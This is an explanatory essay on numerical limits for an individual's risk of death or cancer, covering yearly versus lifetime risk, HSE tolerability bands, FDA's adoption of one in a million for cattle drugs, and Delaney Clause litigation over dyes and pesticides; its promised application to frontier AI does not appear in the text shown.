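# Regulatory thresholds for an individual's risk of death, from one in a million to the UK tolerability bands, and what they imply for frontier AI

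## How an individual's risk of death is stated and limited

Governments permit chemical plants, pesticide residues, nuclear reactors and factory work even though they all kill some of the people exposed to them. Since the 1970s, regulators in the United States and Britain have set numerical thresholds for one person's risk of death or cancer from such a hazard. They use these thresholds to decide which hazards to leave alone, which to reduce and which to forbid.

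The best known of these figures is one in a million, and it has two meanings. In US practice it is usually the chance of getting cancer over a lifetime of exposure. The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), a rule on benzene in the air, aimed to keep as many people as possible at or below a lifetime risk of about one in a million. In Britain the figure is the chance of dying in any one year. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), a policy document from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work and at industrial sites, sets one in a million a year as the level below which a risk is "broadly acceptable". Over a lifetime of about seventy years, the British limit allows about seventy times the risk of the US figure, before counting any other difference in how the agencies measure. Anyone applying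 such limits to a new hazard, such as frontier AI (the most capable AI systems of the day), therefore has to start with what each number measures.

### Yearly and lifetime risk

Individual risk is the probability that one specified or typical exposed person dies from a given hazard. It depends heavily on which person is chosen. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) says that a national average risk of one in twenty million from hang-gliding would be meaningless, because hardly anyone hang-glides. HSE's table gave a risk of 1 in 670 a year for people who do.

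The calculation is longer for an industrial plant. Analysts estimate how often each important kind of failure would occur, how much toxic or radioactive material it would release, what dose would reach a person at a given spot in different weather, and what harm that dose would do. They then add up the results for all the failures to get the risk to someone at that spot.

Converting between years and lifetimes is simple for small risks. If the yearly risk is p and exposure lasts n years, the chance of dying from the hazard at some point in those years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When the result is small, it is very nearly n × p:

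lifetime risk ≈ yearly risk × years of exposure

A risk of death of one in a million over 70 years averages 1 in 70 million per year. HSE put the yearly chance of death by lightning in Britain at about 1 in 10 million, which is about seven times higher. A risk of one in a million per year adds up to roughly 1 in 14,000 over 70 years.

US environmental rules are by convention based on 70 years of exposure, and US workplace rules on 45 working years. The National Academies' *Review of Acceptable Cancer Risk Levels* converts annual risks using both periods. A proposed radiation limit for the public of 1 in 100,000 a year becomes 7 in 10,000 over a lifetime. A death rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took as the most that workers in "safe" industries face, becomes about 4 in 1,000 over a working life.

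Multiplying a yearly risk by the number of years overstates the total when the risks are large. At 1 in 1,000 a year for 45 years it gives 4.5%, close to the exact 4.4%, but at 1 in 100 a year for 70 years it gives 70%, when the exact figure is just over 50%. Dividing a lifetime risk by the number of years also treats the risk as equal in every year, which it rarely is. HSE noted that a radiation worker's added risk of death is essentially zero for the first 10 to 20 years, then builds to a peak 10 to 20 years after exposure stops. A yearly figure for a slow carcinogen is therefore only an average, used to compare its risk with that of falls and crashes.

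### Floors, ceilings and triggers

A figure limits risk only once a regulator attaches a consequence to it. A floor is a level of risk below which the regulator asks for nothing further. A ceiling is a level above which it prohibits the activity. A trigger is a level at which the regulator gains the power to act, but it does not specify how far the risk must then be reduced.

Americans usually call a risk below the floor *de minimis*, from the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. The University of Delaware's *Concept of a De Minimis Risk* defines such risks as too small to be of social concern or to justify spending resources on control. It reports that EPA and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) frequently use a level of one in a million over a 70-year lifetime.

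The British floor is a yearly risk of death of one in a million. HSE wrote that this risk, about the same as that of electrocution at home, is "not altogether negligible", but that people do not change their ordinary behaviour because of it if there is some benefit and someone keeps up the precautions. Operators still have duties below the floor. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major-hazard sites such as chemical works, they may cite codes, standards and established good practice instead of making a case-specific argument, but they must show that these are up to date and fit the site. Above the ceiling, an operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost.

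Regulators can use the same number in any of these ways. In Britain, a 1 in 1,000 risk of death per year is the ceiling for workers. In the United States, 1 in 1,000 is closer to a trigger for regulation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must find a "significant" risk before it may set a standard for a toxic substance, and the Supreme Court suggested in 1980 that a cancer risk of 1 in 1,000 over a working lifetime would be significant.

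HSE's *The tolerability of risk* uses one in a million a year both as a lower threshold for risk from an industrial plant and as an upper limit for risk to a new housing estate. When advising local planners, HSE opposed a new estate if a resident's yearly chance of receiving a dangerous dose of a chemical would exceed that figure. The corresponding risk of death was lower still, because a dangerous dose does not always kill. HSE later explained that planning advice can be stricter because refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs little compared with making an existing site safer.

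EPA described its first-step limit on benzene risk, about 1 in 10,000 over a lifetime, as setting a "floor" for the final standard. It meant the minimum strictness, so the limit is a ceiling on risk. The ceiling is not rigid, since EPA only presumes that risks up to that level are acceptable and may decide otherwise in a particular case. HSE likewise called its figures guidelines, to be applied with common sense.

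### What the number measures

Two agencies can use the same figure of 1 in 10,000 and give quite different protection, partly because they count different outcomes. EPA's figure for benzene is the chance of getting cancer, while HSE's is the chance of dying. Some people survive cancer, so a limit on cases is stricter than the same limit on deaths, by an amount that varies with the type of cancer.

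Deaths also differ in how many years of life are lost. HSE estimated that a fatal cancer from radiation typically shortens life by about 15 years, and a fatal accident by about 35. Weighted by years lost, the cancer death would count as 15/35, or 0.43, of an accidental one. HSE described this correction in an appendix but counted all deaths equally when it compared risks in its main text, and it acknowledged that this made radiation look worse.

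Risk figures also differ in whose risk they describe. EPA uses the "maximum individual risk", which is the risk to a hypothetical person who breathes the highest modelled concentration near a plant 24 hours a day for 70 years. For plants making ethylbenzene and styrene, EPA put this risk at 2 in 100,000. At least 90% of the people it modelled within 20 kilometres faced a risk below 1 in a million, so the most exposed person faced at least 20 times the risk of most neighbours. The expected toll from these plants nationwide was about one cancer case every 300 years.

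HSE also assesses the risk to hypothetical people. For a nuclear site, it suggests a child who is always at home in the nearest house, a person who regularly eats the local food most affected by the plant's discharges, and someone who stays at the worst spot for as long as a release lasts. One reason is that if only real exposure counted, an employer could keep dismissing and replacing workers so that nobody stayed long enough to run much risk, and then argue that the hazard needed no controls.

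Limits on average risk have a similar problem. Michael Barnes, who led the public inquiry into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point, suggested limiting the average risk of death for a plant's workers to 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE declined to adopt this as a standard of tolerability because the average depends on whether the operator counts groups such as contractors or staff who never work with radiation.

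EPA's cancer figures are upper-bound estimates, deliberately set high so that the true risk is unlikely to exceed them. EPA's *Risk Assessment for Carcinogenic Effects* gives the example of a chemical with a unit risk of 1.5 in a million per microgram per cubic metre of air. No more than 1.5 extra tumours should develop among a million people who breathe one microgram per cubic metre of it all their lives. EPA adds that the actual risk is probably lower but may be greater. The bound is not a true statistical confidence limit, because nobody can quantify the assumptions about low doses behind it. The Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life* notes that the actual risk behind a one-in-a-million estimate could be zero.

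Comparing a chemical's upper-bound risk with an ordinary risk based on counted deaths can be misleading. The National Academies report that, at 1984 rates, work-related accidents would kill 2.9 in every 1,000 US employees in firms with 11 or more staff over a 45-year working life. A chemical with an upper-bound risk of 2.9 in 1,000 is probably less dangerous than that, because the accident figure is based on actual deaths and the chemical figure is an upper bound.

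Calculated risks can also be too low. For reactor accidents, HSE allowed for human errors and other factors that the engineers' calculations had missed, and judged that good design could keep these from raising the probability of a large release by a factor of ten or more.

Last, a limit may cover one source of risk or all of them together. HSE's ceiling for the public, 1 in 10,000 a year, applies to any single large plant. A person who lived near three plants, each at the ceiling, would face a risk of 3 in 10,000 a year, even though no plant exceeded the limit. EPA assessed benzene one category of plant at a time, but reserved the right to consider neighbouring facilities and other pollutants. The risk of accidents that kill many people at once is a separate problem, which regulators call societal risk.

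### Risks too small to observe

A one-in-a-million cancer risk is too small to measure by counting cases. HSE reported that about one person in four in Britain died of cancer at the time, or about 250,000 in every million. Chance alone would make that total vary by several hundred between groups of a million, so a single extra death could not be detected. Scientists therefore study high doses, where the effect is clear, and extrapolate to low ones. The main evidence for radiation comes from atomic bomb survivors and patients treated with large doses, while for many chemicals it comes from animal experiments.

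Gold (2003) sets out the standard procedure for chemicals. Analysts first use an animal experiment to estimate the dose that gives tumours to an extra 10% of the animals, called the TD10. To allow for chance, they replace this dose with the lower end of its 95% confidence range. They then draw a straight line from that point down to zero, unless the evidence supports a curve at lower doses. Using the lower dose makes the line steeper, which is one reason the final risk estimate is cautious.

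Suppose the lower limit on the TD10 for some chemical is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The method treats the risk at that dose as 10% and assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose, so the risk is one in a million at 0.0001 milligrams per kilogram a day. That dose is 100,000 times smaller than the starting dose, and the ratio is the same for every chemical because 10% is 100,000 times one in a million. No feasible experiment can check the assumption across most of that range.

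The assumption behind the straight line is the linear no-threshold model: cancer risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero, so no dose is free of risk. HSE reckoned in 1992 that radiation causes 5 fatal cancers per 100,000 people for every millisievert each receives. (The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose, and the average person in Britain received about 2 a year from natural sources.) On the linear model:

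- 100,000 people × 1 millisievert each × 0.00005 = 5 deaths
- 1,000,000 people × 0.1 millisieverts each × 0.00005 = 5 deaths

Each person in the larger group runs a tenth of the risk, and the expected number of deaths is the same.

Whether the risk from radiation stays proportional to dose at low doses has long been disputed. HSE conceded that there was little or no direct evidence of harm at those doses, but it thought the assumption of proportionality reasonable and observed that the early studies of nuclear workers, though imprecise, did not contradict it. Critics argue for a threshold below which radiation does no harm, or for hormesis, the idea that small doses are protective. If they are right, many of the deaths that the linear model predicts will never happen. For chemicals, EPA uses a straight line unless there is enough evidence for another shape, so a linear estimate may reflect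 a lack of evidence as much as a finding about the substance.

Under the model, there is also no safe dose at which regulators could set a limit. In its water-quality criteria for benzene, EPA (1980) reasoned that if no dose is safe, full protection requires a concentration of zero, but acknowledged that zero might not be attainable. It therefore listed concentrations of 6.6, 0.66 and 0.066 micrograms per litre, which correspond to lifetime cancer risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. To choose among them, someone must first decide how much risk is acceptable.

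## The FDA, cattle drugs and the choice of one in a million

The Food and Drug Administration was the first US agency known to have faced that decision, because of a cattle drug. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which bars any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. In 1962 it made an exception for livestock drugs, known as the DES proviso after diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that farmers used to make cattle grow faster. The proviso let farmers give animals a drug that causes cancer as long as inspectors using a government-approved test found no residue of it in the meat.

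### A residue that nobody could prove absent

A chemical test can show only that the amount of a drug in meat is too small for the test to detect, not that the meat contains none. The FDA acknowledged in the Federal Register (1973), the government's journal of rules and notices, that many of its zero limits dated from years when tests were much less sensitive. As tests improved, they could detect residue from a drug that had previously left "no residue", even though neither the drug nor the meat had changed.

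At a U.S. Senate hearing in the early 1970s, a speaker cited Department of Agriculture figures showing DES in 2.27% of the cattle tested after slaughter, and said it was appearing four times as often as six months earlier. In a September 1979 decision in the Federal Register, the FDA Commissioner found that low levels of the hormone would appear even in the meat of cattle treated exactly as the agency had approved. Some animals still had part of the DES implant in them 120 days after receiving it.

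The FDA therefore had to specify how sensitive a test must be. A crude test would miss residues large enough to matter, but if the FDA required the most sensitive test available, each advance in chemistry could make another drug illegal. The agency decided to work out how small a residue had to be for its cancer risk to be negligible, and then to require a test that could detect that amount. To do this, it needed a method for calculating very small risks and a level of risk it would disregard.

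### Mantel and Bryan's "virtually safe" dose

Two scientists at the National Cancer Institute had already supplied both. According to *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (1991), by the toxicologist Kathryn Kelly, their work began with a food scare. Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, traces of a cancer-causing herbicide turned up in cranberries, and the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare advised people not to buy them. His department then asked the institute which carcinogens were safe, and at what levels.

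In *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, Mantel and Bryan (1961) argued that because no experiment can demonstrate absolute safety, nobody could find a safe dose without first choosing a permissible level of risk. They proposed calling a dose "virtually safe" if its risk was no more than one in 100 million.

Toxicologists usually set limits for other poisons by finding a dose that did animals no harm and dividing it by a safety factor, often 100. That method assumes that small enough doses do nothing at all. Mantel and Bryan thought it less reliable for carcinogens, and proposed four steps instead:

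1. Give a group of animals a known dose and count the tumours.
2. Replace the observed tumour rate with a statistical upper limit, the highest true rate that the result leaves plausible. They used a 99% assurance level.
3. From that point, draw a line down towards lower doses, using a slope shallow enough that the risk is unlikely to fall more slowly in reality.
4. Read off the dose at which the line reaches the chosen risk.

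Suppose 100 animals each receive 1 milligram of a chemical per kilogram of body weight every day, and none develops a tumour. The true tumour rate could still be above zero. If it were 4.5%, the chance of seeing no tumours in 100 animals would be 0.955¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. The method therefore treats the risk at that dose as 4.5%.

The line in the third step is straight only on a special scale, called the probit scale, which expresses a probability as a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A risk of 4.5% is 1.7 standard deviations below the middle. Mantel and Bryan suggested a slope of one, which means that each tenfold cut in dose moves the risk down by one more standard deviation:

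- 1 milligram: 4.5%
- 0.1 milligrams: 0.35%
- 0.01 milligrams: about 1 in 10,000
- 0.001 milligrams: about 1.3 in a million
- 0.0001 milligrams: about 0.6 in 100 million

Each tenfold cut in dose reduces the risk by a larger factor than the one before, from about 13 for the first cut to more than 200 for the last. The permitted dose therefore changes much less than the accepted risk. Raising the risk limit a hundredfold, from one in 100 million to one in a million, raises the permitted dose only about sevenfold, from 0.12 to 0.87 micrograms (thousandths of a milligram).

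The slope matters more. On a steeper line the risk falls faster as the dose falls, so the permitted dose is larger. The table gives the permitted daily dose for the same experiment, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight, under two slopes on the probit scale and under the linear no-threshold model.

| Chosen lifetime risk | Probit slope of one | Probit slope of two | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
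| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5 | 97 | 2.2 |
| 1 in a million | 0.87 | 30 | 0.022 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.12 | 11 | 0.00022 |

Mantel and Bryan described the definition of virtual safety, the assurance level and the slope as arbitrary, and wrote that other definitions might suit other circumstances.

### From one in 100 million to one in a million

In July 1973, the FDA proposed a modified form of the procedure (38 FR 19226). It would estimate the slope from each drug's own animal data, rather than assume a slope of one, and use the lower 90% confidence limit of that estimate. If that limit were two, the permitted dose in the example would be about 90 times higher at the same nominal risk. Crump (2018), in *Cancer Risk Assessment and the Biostatistical Revolution of the 1970s*, notes that apparently no regulator ever used the procedure in its original form.

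The figure of one in 100 million appears in the 1973 document only as an example, in the explanatory text and not in the proposed regulation. The FDA called the resulting exposure level "arbitrary but conservative".

Much of the proposal dealt with turning a risk figure into something an inspector or a farmer could use. People eat turkey kidneys less often than beef, so the same residue is less dangerous in kidneys. FDA planned to allow for this by looking at the people who eat the most of each food. It would also allow for how many animals receive a drug. If a disease affects at most 10% of animals, FDA put a consumer's chance of continuous daily exposure to the drug at no more than 0.1. A calculated risk of one in 10 million from continuous exposure would then be a true risk of one in 100 million.

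As a result, farmers had to wait between the last dose and slaughter. In FDA's example, residues take 72 hours on average to fall to the required level. The agency adds 27 hours for variation between animals and rounds the total of 99 hours up to 5 days.

For hormones that animals produce naturally, such as estradiol, the FDA proposed to treat meat as suspect if it contained more of the hormone than meat from 99% of untreated animals. This test required no risk figure and no judgement about acceptable risk, but it could not work for DES, which animals do not produce naturally.

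In its final rule of February 1977 (42 FR 10412), the FDA kept the Mantel–Bryan calculation but raised the maximum risk to one in a million, which it described as "of insignificant public health concern". For comparison, it noted that the average risk of dying in a motor accident was about 1 in 4,000 a year.

That comparison is between a yearly risk and a lifetime one. Over 70 years, 1 in 4,000 a year adds up to about 1.7%, so the risk from driving was some 17,000 times the drug limit, rather than the 250 times found by comparing the two figures directly. The mismatch weakened FDA's case. But even when corrected, the comparison gives no reason to prefer one in a million to another small figure. A lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 would also have been far below the risk from driving, which was about 170 times higher.

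FDA proposed the rule again in March 1979 (44 FR 17070) and explained the change more fully. Many commenters on the 1973 proposal had called one in 100 million unnecessarily strict, and the agency had come to agree that the figure restricted drugs too much for too little gain in public health. It now said that an acceptable risk should not significantly increase human cancer but should otherwise be as high as possible, because Congress had meant to permit some of these drugs. Outside suggestions had ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. FDA wrote that it was difficult to choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and that it had chosen 1 in a million, the more cautious figure, to protect public health.

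In *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (2019), Joseph Rodricks, who was an FDA scientist when the figure was chosen, credits it to the agency's general counsel, Peter Barton Hutt. He writes that Hutt proposed one in a million after long discussions with Rodricks and others, and meant it to go with a linear model because several publications had shown that the Mantel–Bryan method could underestimate risks at low doses. The 1977 rule adopted the new figure but still used Mantel–Bryan, and the linear model became official later. The National Academies also record both changes, and attribute the new figure to public comment.

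Changing the method can affect the permitted dose more than changing the risk limit. In the worked example, the original Mantel–Bryan procedure with a limit of one in 100 million gives a permitted dose of 0.12 micrograms, while a linear model with a limit of one in a million gives 0.022 micrograms. Although the FDA accepted a stated risk 100 times higher, the permitted dose would have fallen by a factor of about five. Compared with a calculation using a probit slope of two, it would have fallen by a factor of about 500.

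### Kelly's charge that the figure has no basis

By 1991 regulators were applying one in a million far beyond animal drugs, including to pesticides and the clean-up of hazardous waste sites. Kelly tried to find out where the figure came from by searching the literature and running an informal telephone survey. Her contacts included the White House, EPA, FDA, the Department of Agriculture, two former heads of EPA, Greenpeace and major law firms. She reports that no official at any agency using the figure knew its basis. One person thought it was the chance of being struck by lightning, another had assumed that someone liked the sound of the phrase, and a third described a political decision made in private in the 1970s.

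Kelly traced the figure to the FDA's rules and, through them, to Mantel and Bryan. She concluded that its use as a definition of acceptable risk had "no scientific or regulatory basis" and that the public had hardly debated it.

Her best-known evidence is Mantel's reported reply when asked how he had chosen one in 100 million: "We just pulled it out of a hat." The remark is second-hand, since Kelly does not say who asked him or when, and it concerns Mantel's figure, not the one FDA adopted. The 1961 paper is better evidence for the same point, because it calls its figure arbitrary.

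No scientific finding produced the limit of one in a million, and the same would be true of any other limit, because an experiment can help to estimate the risk at a given dose but cannot establish how much risk people should have to bear. Mantel and Bryan had made this point in 1961, and FDA wrote in the 1979 proposal that for carcinogens it had "squarely to face the level of risk". The older safety factors also involved a choice, though a less visible one. Lehman and Fitzhugh, the FDA toxicologists behind the factor of 100, conceded in *100-Fold Margin of Safety* (1954) that no scientific or mathematical method could produce an absolute value for it.

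The claim that the figure lacked a regulatory basis is weaker. The officials Kelly telephoned did not know FDA's reasons, but FDA had published them twelve years earlier, along with the alternatives it considered and its doubts about choosing between them. Kelly also writes that FDA received only two comments on the proposed rules, whereas FDA referred in 1979 to many comments on the original figure alone. Kelly and FDA may have been counting different rounds of consultation. Either way, the suggestions differed by a factor of 5,000, which is evidence of some real disagreement.

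Publishing reasons does not make them good ones, and FDA's do not lead all the way to one in a million. If the limit should be as high as possible without significantly increasing cancer, then 1 in 10,000 was the right choice unless it failed that test, and FDA settled the matter by general caution. The number of people eating meat suggests a stronger argument. About 220 million people lived in the United States in 1977. If all of them had faced the maximum risk throughout their lives, the expected number of cancers would have been:

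- at 1 in 10,000: 22,000 over 70 years, or about 310 a year
- at 1 in a million: 220 over 70 years, or about 3 a year
- at 1 in 100 million: about 2 over 70 years

On these figures, a risk of 1 in 10,000 seems too high to call insignificant for a drug in the national meat supply. Tightening the limit from one in a million to one in 100 million would prevent at most about three cases a year.

The same calculation supports Kelly's complaint about waste sites. If 1,000 people live near a site and each faces a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of cancers is 0.1. FDA's figure suited a product nearly everyone ate, and Kelly objects that other agencies applied it to places where few people were exposed and the costs were enormous. She cites estimates of up to a trillion dollars for cleaning up the listed US sites. A resident could reply that his own risk is the same however few neighbours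 he has, and that he gets nothing in return for it.

Kelly also argues that FDA meant one in a million as a level below which a risk could be ignored, and that others mistook it for the highest risk anyone should accept. She compares this mistake to treating one mile an hour as the highest safe speed for a car because a car at that speed is practically standing still. FDA's wording was less clear, since in 1979 it called the figure an "acceptable risk level". Its practice fits her reading better. For fish contaminated with PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, FDA judged that a limit with an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000 gave adequate protection. The National Academies report that FDA considered how widespread the contamination was and the value of fish as food, and did not call the risk insignificant.

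FDA issued the final rule in December 1987. Under it, meat had "no residue" if what remained posed an insignificant risk, which FDA equated with a maximum lifetime cancer risk to the test animals of about one in a million. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel later concluded that the law did not support this definition, and FDA proposed to delete it in *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"*. The Code of Federal Regulations still contains rules on carcinogenic drugs for livestock that date from 1987. The 1987 rule came too late to affect DES, whose approval FDA had withdrawn in 1979.

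## Food colours and a law that allows no negligible risk

The 1962 exception that let FDA look for an acceptable residue of DES applied only to substances given to livestock. The 1958 Delaney Clause still covered most other things that manufacturers add to food, and Congress had extended it to colours in 1960. Under both versions, FDA may not approve an additive that it finds "to induce cancer in man or animal", however small the risk to people and however useful the additive.

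The clause began as a reaction to FDA's decision to allow small amounts of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court recounts that Representative James Delaney told Congress the decision had opened a door to carcinogens that "should be slammed shut and locked". Scientists testified that nobody could determine a safe dose of a carcinogen, so Congress banned them all.

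### Packaging and the meaning of "additive"

The clause applies only to substances that count as additives, and in the 1970s FDA and several manufacturers disagreed over whether a plastic bottle did. The bottles contained traces of acrylonitrile, a raw material of the plastic, which could pass into the drink. Tests on a new bottle with very little acrylonitrile found none in the test liquid, but they could not detect less than 10 parts per billion. FDA projected from other bottles that some must be passing into the drink, and it banned the new bottle too. It wrote at one point that any migration at all made a substance an additive.

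On that reading almost everything that touches food is an additive, because a few molecules will pass between any two materials in contact. In *Monsanto Company v. Kennedy* (1979), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that Congress could not have meant this. To call a substance an additive, FDA had to find that it entered food in "more than insignificant amounts", and the agency could disregard migration too small to raise any safety concern if it gave its reasons. The court sent the case back to FDA. By then chemists could detect 0.1 parts per billion, a hundredth of the lowest concentration they could detect during FDA's hearings.

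The ruling gave FDA discretion over what counts as an additive, but it did not settle what the agency could do about an additive it had already found to cause cancer.

### Public Citizen v. Young

FDA claimed discretion there too. In June 1985 its commissioner, Frank Young, told the consumer group Public Citizen that he could approve colours with insignificant risks even if they caused cancer in animals, according to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet. The Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* described this as overturning more than 25 years of interpretation. In August 1986 the agency approved two such dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for external cosmetics.

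The FDA accepted that both dyes caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists put the lifetime risk to users at no more than one in 9 million for Red No. 19 and one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17. The agency argued that it could ignore any risk below one in a million, the figure it had already chosen for cattle drugs. If all 240 million or so Americans had faced the panel's worst-case risk for life, Red No. 19 would have caused about 27 cancers over 70 years. Orange No. 17 would have had about a one in 80 chance of causing a single case over the same period.

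Public Citizen sued and won. In the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), Judge Stephen Williams agreed that the risks were trivial. He compared them with eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a poison made by mould, every 250 days. That carried a lifetime risk of one in a million, nine times the risk from Red No. 19. Courts often let agencies overlook trivial matters even where a statute has no exception for them, unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid". Williams concluded, "with some reluctance", that Congress had been that rigid in this law.

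He started with the text. For other hazards, the statute requires FDA to consider how much of a colour people consume, its cumulative effect and suitable safety factors. For carcinogens, it lists no such factors. If the agency finds that a colour induces cancer in animals, the colour "shall not be listed". Because the two provisions are side by side, Congress seemed to have withheld discretion on purpose.

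The legislative history supported the same conclusion. In 1960 some scientists had asked a House committee to let experts approve a minute amount of a carcinogen if they judged it probably harmless. The committee refused, saying that this would weaken the clause. It quoted Arthur Flemming, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, who thought that FDA's scientists should have full discretion to decide whether a substance caused cancer, but no discretion to allow it once they found that it did. His reason was that nobody knew how to set a safe dose. If that changed, he said, his department would ask Congress for more authority.

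After the lawsuit began, FDA also argued that "induce cancer" was a term of art, so a dye that gave animals tumours might not "induce cancer" in the legal sense if the risk to people was trivial. Williams rejected this as the same exception under another name. Laboratories were already testing animals at high doses in 1960, and Congress knew it was relying on such experiments.

The court's reading of the text is hard to fault, and Congress had shown in 1962, with DES, that it would write an exception when it wanted one. The argument from history is weaker. Flemming objected that nobody could find a dose with no effect, but FDA claimed to know roughly how large the risk was, not to have found such a dose. Mantel and Bryan published their method for estimating such risks in 1961, a year after the committee's report. Williams answered that if Congress would not allow doses that experts thought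 harmless, it would not have allowed doses with a real but negligible risk. That does not quite follow, because a Congress worried about how little was known might have welcomed a reliable upper limit on the risk. Flemming's promise to return to Congress is the better answer, because it suggests that FDA needed a new law before acting on the new science, even if it was right about the science.

The clause is harder to defend as policy. Williams pointed out that it could make people less safe. A manufacturer barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a risk of one in 20 million might switch to one that was toxic in some other way, with a risk of one in 10 million. In 1960 supporters of the clause had argued that colours offered only "eye appeal" and that people could do without the dangerous ones.

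A flat ban also protects people if the risk estimate is wrong, which is a better reason for banning Red No. 19 than for banning Orange No. 17. If the panel's estimate for Red No. 19 was too low by a factor of nine, the true risk was one in a million. FDA said the panel had used cautious assumptions, but in the cattle-drug example, switching models alone changed the permitted dose about fortyfold. For the risk from Orange No. 17 to reach one in a million, the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 19,000.

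The cosmetics industry asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Justice Department opposed the request in *Cosmetic, Toiletry and Fragrance Association v. Public Citizen*, a brief for the federal agencies that had lost, and the Court declined to hear the case in 1988.

### Impurities and untested packaging

FDA could still approve some colours that posed a small cancer risk. Under its "constituents" policy, it tests a colour as a whole and assesses any carcinogenic impurity separately. Another appeals court had accepted this policy in *Scott v. FDA* (1984), a case about Green No. 5. The dye contained traces of a carcinogen but had not itself caused cancer in test animals, so the Delaney Clause did not apply. FDA could therefore judge the impurity under the ordinary safety standard, where it also used a risk of one in a million as a dividing line.

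The policy fits the wording of the clause, but a dye can pass simply because the experiment is too small. Suppose an impurity gives tumours to 10% of animals at some dose and makes up a thousandth of a dye. On the linear model, animals that eat the same dose of the dye have an added risk of 0.01%, or one tumour in 10,000 animals. A test on 100 animals would almost certainly miss this risk. Williams acknowledged that if the impurity has no safe dose, any dye that contains it would seem to be a carcinogen too.

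For packaging, FDA converted the discretion it had won in the Monsanto case into a number. Its threshold-of-regulation rule of 1995 exempts a packaging substance from the usual approval process if it would make up no more than 0.5 parts per billion of a person's diet. To derive this figure, FDA took several hundred chemicals that had caused tumours in animals and extrapolated their risks to low doses in a straight line. It then chose a concentration at which most of them would pose a lifetime risk below one in a million. For a 60-kilogram adult who consumes 3 kilograms of food and drink a day, the limit works out as follows:

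- 3,000 grams × 0.5 parts per billion = 1.5 micrograms a day
- 1.5 micrograms ÷ 60 kilograms = 0.025 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day

At that intake, the linear model gives a risk of one in a million for a carcinogen that causes tumours in half the animals at 12.5 milligrams per kilogram a day. Stronger carcinogens pose a higher risk, so the rule relies partly on most packaging chemicals not being carcinogens. If one in ten were carcinogens, and a third of those posed a risk above one in a million, about 3% of untested substances would exceed that level.

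The exemption does not cover substances already known to cause cancer. A dye with an estimated risk of one in 19 billion therefore cannot go into lipstick, even though an untested chemical can enter food when its risk is probably below one in a million.

The definition of a food additive excludes ingredients that experts generally recognise as safe. Since 1958, companies have been able to decide for themselves whether an ingredient qualifies, without telling FDA. In August 2026 the agency proposed requiring companies to notify it, according to Reuters' *FDA moves to increase oversight of food additives* (2026).

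### Pesticides and the 1996 law

EPA, which sets limits for pesticides in food, could allow a carcinogenic pesticide on raw crops if the benefits justified the risk. The residue could remain in processed food as long as its concentration did not exceed the limit for the raw crop. Above that limit, the residue counted as a food additive and the Delaney Clause applied.

The concentration of a pesticide in food is a poor guide to risk. If drying grapes reduces their weight to a quarter and removes none of the pesticide, the concentration quadruples, but someone who eats 100 raisins takes in no more pesticide than someone who eats 100 grapes.

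In 1988 EPA found that four pesticides caused cancer but continued to allow them in processed foods, including raisins and tomato products, because it considered the risk negligible. It generally applied that term to a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or less (Los Angeles Times, 1993). *Opening the Door for Carcinogens*, a commentary in the Los Angeles Times, objected that the policy gave broad discretion to a "highly politicized EPA". A ban with no exceptions leaves officials less discretion.

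The Ninth Circuit struck the policy down in 1992. EPA argued that Congress had not had pesticides in mind when it passed the clause, but the court pointed out that Aramite was a pesticide. Like the judges in Washington, it left any change to Congress. After the Supreme Court let the ruling stand, EPA officials said they might have to ban at least 32 pesticides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. William Reilly, who had run the agency, warned that farmers might replace low-risk pesticides with more harmful ones. The ruling also threatened uses on raw crops because, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress, EPA's policy was to cancel a pesticide's raw-food limit if the agency could not approve the residue in processed food.

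In 1996 Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which removed pesticide residues from the definition of a food additive, so the Delaney Clause no longer applied to them. EPA may now permit a residue if there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from people's total exposure to it. In its report on the bill, the House committee interpreted this standard, for carcinogens with no safe dose, as a lifetime risk of about one in a million. EPA could therefore again use much the same threshold that the court had stopped it from using. Congress left the clause in force for colours and other food additives.

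### Red No. 3

The clause is why FDA is now removing Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye that US manufacturers have used in food since 1907. FDA explains the decision in *Color Additive Petition From Center for Science in the Public Interest* (2025). Two long-term feeding studies, published together in 1987, found thyroid tumours in male rats whose diet contained up to 4% dye. Researchers found no such effect in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs. The dye appears to raise levels of a hormone that stimulates the rats' thyroid glands, which then overgrow and can develop tumours. Rodents are much more sensitive to this than people, and studies in people have not shown that the dye consistently changes thyroid hormones.

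FDA estimated that the heaviest consumers of the dye take in 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Male rats showed no relevant hormone effects at 35.8 milligrams per kilogram a day. The agency calls this a 210-fold margin, although its two figures differ by a factor of about 143. It judged thyroid tumours in people unlikely at current intakes and found that the dye met the ordinary standard of "a reasonable certainty of no harm".

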